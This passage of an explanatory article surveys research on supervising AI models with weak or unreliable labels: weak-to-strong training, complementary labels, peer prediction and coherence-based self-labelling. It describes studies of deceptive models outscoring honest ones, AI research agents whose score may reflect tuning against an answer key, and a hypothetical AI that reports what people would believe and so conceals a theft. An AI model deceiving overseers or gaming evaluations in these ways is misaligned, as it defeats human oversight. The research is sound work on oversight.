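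The team improved the results on language questions by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened results when the student was not much larger than the supervisor, which makes sense, because favoring the student's predictions over the labels helps only if the predictions are more accurate.

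There was also direct evidence that students imitated their supervisors. On the ChatGPT task, students much larger than their supervisors improved at first but got worse before they had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that point requires an answer key.

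Larger students copied the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold with human supervisors. Human mistakes could be easier to imitate than the ones in the experiment, because a future model will probably have learned in detail what mistakes people make, whereas GPT-4 may never have learned what mistakes a much smaller model makes.

### Later results on weak supervision

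Later experiments found more cases where the method fails. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers whose supervisors labeled pictures unlike their own training data. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines models trained on preferences about helpfulness and safety, and describes students that become confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots. It suggests that variance in the student's predictions could serve as an early warning. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several ways to improve the original method and found possible signs of a consistent benefit from only one, a version of the confidence reward.

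Mathematical work helps explain when a student can outperform its teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which teacher and student both learn from limited data. If the teacher's errors come mainly from chance variation in its data, a well-tuned student's errors can always shrink faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. If they come mainly from bias, this is possible only in some settings. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses early stopping, which lets the student learn the teacher's useful patterns before it copies too many mistakes. These results fit the experiments, but the models are far simpler than a language model, and neither paper shows developers how to recognise persuasive errors in human labels.

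Another approach is to discard bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. The student then learns only from the labels the network predicts are correct. This should work well if the supervisor's internal activity differs when its labels are wrong. The method is harder to apply to people, because developers can't read their internal activity. Training the network also presumably requires some questions with known answers.

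The highest reported PGR comes from research by AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under weak supervision. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while the agents recovered 97% in five. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

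There are good reasons to be cautious about the 97%. The Decoder reports, in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, that the results then "vanished in production". The agents also had access to an evaluation server, and calculating a PGR requires an answer key. A search that repeatedly tests ideas against a key may find one that suits those particular questions. The agents would not have that score to guide them on questions that nobody can answer.

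### Training on easy questions

A developer could also avoid bad labels by training only on questions that people can check, then using the model on harder ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, a model might learn to mark short proofs that mathematicians have checked and then mark longer ones. Peter Hase and colleagues discussed this idea in their 2024 paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*.

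The method assumes that what the model learns on easy questions continues to work on hard ones. This can fail even when the labels are perfect. On short proofs, "this proof is valid" and "a mathematician would find no error in this proof" are true of the same proofs, so the model can't learn from the labels which one the developer wants. The two differ only on long proofs with errors that mathematicians miss, and the training data contains none of those.

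A developer can test the method by holding back from training some moderately hard questions with known answers. If a model trained on school mathematics correctly marks university mathematics, the developer has some reason to trust it on slightly harder questions. Like sandwiching, this test only provides evidence about questions that somebody could eventually check.

### Experts who can only rule out an answer

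Many experts know enough to reject an answer but not enough to supply the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist who can say that a patient's illness isn't cardiovascular without knowing what it is. The paper calls such a judgement a complementary label and shows how to use many of them to estimate a model's accuracy.

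Suppose each question has K options and one right answer. For each question, the developer picks one option at random and asks the expert responsible for that option whether it is right. If the expert says yes, the developer has an ordinary label. If the expert says no, the developer has ruled out one wrong option, and each of the K − 1 wrong options was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Now suppose the model is right with probability A. It can choose the excluded option only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. When it is wrong, there is a one in K − 1 chance that its choice is the option the expert excluded. Therefore

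share of answers that match the excluded option = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

and rearranging this gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers that match the excluded option.

With four options, a model that chooses the excluded one on 10% of questions is right on 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70% of them. On the remaining 20%, it chooses a wrong option that the rater did not exclude.

Each complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of one ordinary label, it needs

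1 + (K − 2) / A

complementary labels. That is nearly four if there are four options and the model is right 70% of the time. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on benchmarks with known answers. The table compares the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano according to the full answer key with an estimate from a few hundred excluded options (120 for the science questions). The estimates are averages over three runs:

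| Questions | Accuracy with the full key | Estimate from excluded options | Typical error of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 77.0% | ±8.0 points |
| Medical licensing (MedQA) | 92.7% | 92.7% | ±2.7 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 59.2% | ±9.4 points |

The averages are close, but the estimate from a single run on the science questions could easily be wrong by nine points. Combining complementary labels with a smaller number of ordinary ones gave steadier estimates.

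The method did worst when the model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. Even with 15 excluded industries for every ordinary label, the complementary labels gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a typical error of 16.5 points, compared with 19.4% and 7.1 points for the ordinary labels. The larger version of the dataset produced steadier estimates.

Yin and colleagues also used the excluded options to guide two programs that search for better ways to organise a model's work, such as by choosing when it should check its own answer. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical abstracts. The team scored candidates in two ways, by how often they avoided the excluded option and by estimated accuracy, and reported whichever version did better, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

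The team made the complementary labels from the answer keys, without any cardiologists, so the experiments confirm the formula but don't show how accurate it is when experts make mistakes. The formula magnifies some of these mistakes. Suppose 5% of the excluded options are actually right. A model with 70% accuracy would then match the excluded option 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 61%.

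Persuasive errors instead make the estimate too high. If the model gives a convincing but wrong diagnosis of heart disease, the cardiologist may accept it, and the developer will record it as an ordinary label instead of an excluded option. If experts accepted every wrong answer, the model would never choose an excluded option, and its estimated accuracy would be 100%. Experts therefore need to recognise a wrong answer in their own field, though they don't need to know the right one.

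The method also requires a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work comes with such a list. When a large software service fails, for example, each team may be able to show that the bug isn't in its own component. It is hard to see how to divide a legal brief this way.

### Paying raters for truthful reports

Some raters could judge an answer but have no reason to try, because nobody can tell their honest judgements from guesses. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports, instead of paying them to agree.

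Suppose that 90% of replies are correct and that careful raters judge each reply correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. If one rater finds what looks like an error, there is still a 62% chance that a second rater will approve the reply, because most replies are correct. A rater paid for agreeing with the second rater would therefore approve the reply despite the apparent error.

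Under peer prediction, the platform uses the first rater's report to forecast the second. If the first rater rejects the reply, the platform forecasts a 38% chance that the second will reject it. If the first approves it, the forecast is 22%. The payment in dollars might be

2 + ln(probability that the forecast gave to the second rater's actual report).

The rater who has noticed an apparent error can then expect the following:

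| First rater's report | Payment if the second approves | Payment if the second rejects | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject (honest) | $1.51 | $1.04 | $1.33 |
| Approve (dishonest) | $1.76 | $0.47 | $1.26 |

Raters earn more by reporting honestly because a logarithmic payment is highest on average when the forecast matches the real probabilities. If everyone else reports honestly, no rater can earn more by lying, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

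Raters can also reach an uninformative equilibrium, in which they all approve every reply without reading it. Each then earns $1.76 per reply, while honest raters average about $1.44, and nobody gains by being the only one to reject a reply. Raters who talk to each other could easily find this equilibrium. The platform also has to know how common good replies are and how accurate its raters are, or its forecasts will be wrong.

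Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, avoids the second problem by asking raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer's score is

ln(actual share of raters who gave it / share that raters predicted).

Suppose 30% of raters say that a treaty never existed, although raters predicted that only 10% would. That answer scores ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10. The other 70% say that the treaty existed, compared with a predicted 90%, so their answer scores ln(0.7 / 0.9) = −0.25. Raters receive a separate payment for accurate predictions.

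The scheme assumes that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the treaty is fictitious should therefore expect this view to be more common than the group predicts, and can expect to gain by reporting it. If there are enough raters, and they start from the same assumptions about the group, honest answering is again an equilibrium.

Peer prediction can discourage lying and laziness, but it can't supply knowledge that the raters lack. Both schemes reward raters for saying what they believe, even when they are wrong. A rater who believes a fluent false reply should approve it, and will do well if other raters have made the same mistake.

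### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the helpful answer, the source, earns

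ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the source earns 1.10. An empty answer that would fit any question earns nothing. If every model gave the same empty answer and the expert knew this, the models would all earn nothing, so this version removes the incentive for universal approval.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, provided everyone has the same prior beliefs. Another equilibrium can give the same reward, because if all the models swapped "true" and "false", their answers would be just as useful for predicting one another. When prior beliefs differ, a weaker guarantee holds if there are enough models and experts from the same population.

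In one experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly. Only one of the four models that supplied answers was instructed to deceive, so the expert could usually compare a lie with honest answers.

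Weak experts were often better than strong ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone gains little from a witness, while a juror who needs the witness is hurt more by a lie. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 80% of questions, but on only 54% when the models were its own size. In one exception to the pattern, a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest version of a larger model higher only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

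The results are weaker for correctness than for honesty. The best correlation between peer prediction scores and whether individual answers were correct was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for direct ratings by the largest AI rater. With the largest expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be small, but this doesn't explain a negative one. When they compared average scores with average accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

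Deceptive models can also outscore honest ones by outnumbering them. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened once at least half of the models were deceptive. Peer prediction held up better with a much weaker expert, though not in every comparison when three of the four models were deceptive. The theorems don't cover models that coordinate their lies. Models often share errors even without coordinating, and peer prediction would reward them for a misconception they all hold.

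### Looking for answers that fit together

The most radical approach uses no human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together. They call the method internal coherence maximisation, and score a set of labels by

α × (sum of the log-probability of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions.

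The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express the same concept. Labelling every example "true" would also make the labels predictable, so the second part penalises simple contradictions, such as calling two different answers to a sum correct. α sets the balance between the two parts.

Because trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, the program starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It chooses the label to which the model gives the highest probability based on the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a bad start. The model then trains on the finished labels.

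The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels:

| Task | Model's own labels | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | Not tested |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | Not tested | 65.5% |

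The researchers were sceptical of results this good, so they repeated the experiment with the correct labels removed from the files. One of them also reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code. In another test, models had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, as good as one trained on the correct labels.

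The team also used the method, with 5,000 comparisons and no human labels, to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model then scored this assistant against one trained with Anthropic's human labels. The two did about equally well overall, though the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. This is decent evidence that human preference labels add less than their cost might suggest, but a score from another reward model can't show whether either assistant's persuasive claims were true.

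The method assumes that the concept the developer wants is prominent in the model's understanding. To show what happens when it isn't, the researchers pretended to like only poems that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and its labels were no better than guesses. A developer would notice that failure quickly, but would find it harder to notice labels that fit together around a concept that resembles truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that people can't detect and that are more prominent to the model than truth.

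### Truth and what people would believe

One such concept is what people would believe. In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the problem with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and fools the camera, which still shows the diamond in place. The system's internal model of the vault represents the theft, but a person watching the screen doesn't know about it.

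Suppose developers train the system to answer questions about the vault, using examples that people have checked. It could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person who saw the picture would say, which the report calls human simulation. Both strategies give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If some labels contain human mistakes, human simulation fits the training data better.

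Human simulation would also pass a test of coherence. "The diamond is in the vault", "nobody has stolen it" and "the camera is working" are consistent, and a model that has learned how people think could predict each from the others. Removing human labels eliminates one reason for a model to imitate people's mistakes, but a search for coherent labels could still find what people believe rather than what is true.

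*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for trusting coherence anyway. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that a pretrained model can describe briefly, and argues that pretrained models are the best guide available because they have learned from the most data. That argument is a good reason to prefer a pretrained model's judgement to an arbitrary rule. It is less reassuring about the vault, because much of the data was written by people and includes their mistaken beliefs.

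The result on common misconceptions is the best evidence against the objection. If the Llama model had labelled answers by what most people believe, it should have done badly on a test built around popular mistakes, but it was right 90.9% of the time. At least for those questions, its most coherent set of labels was close to the truth. However, people had already corrected these misconceptions, often in text the model could have learned from, and no such text exists for mistakes that no one has noticed.
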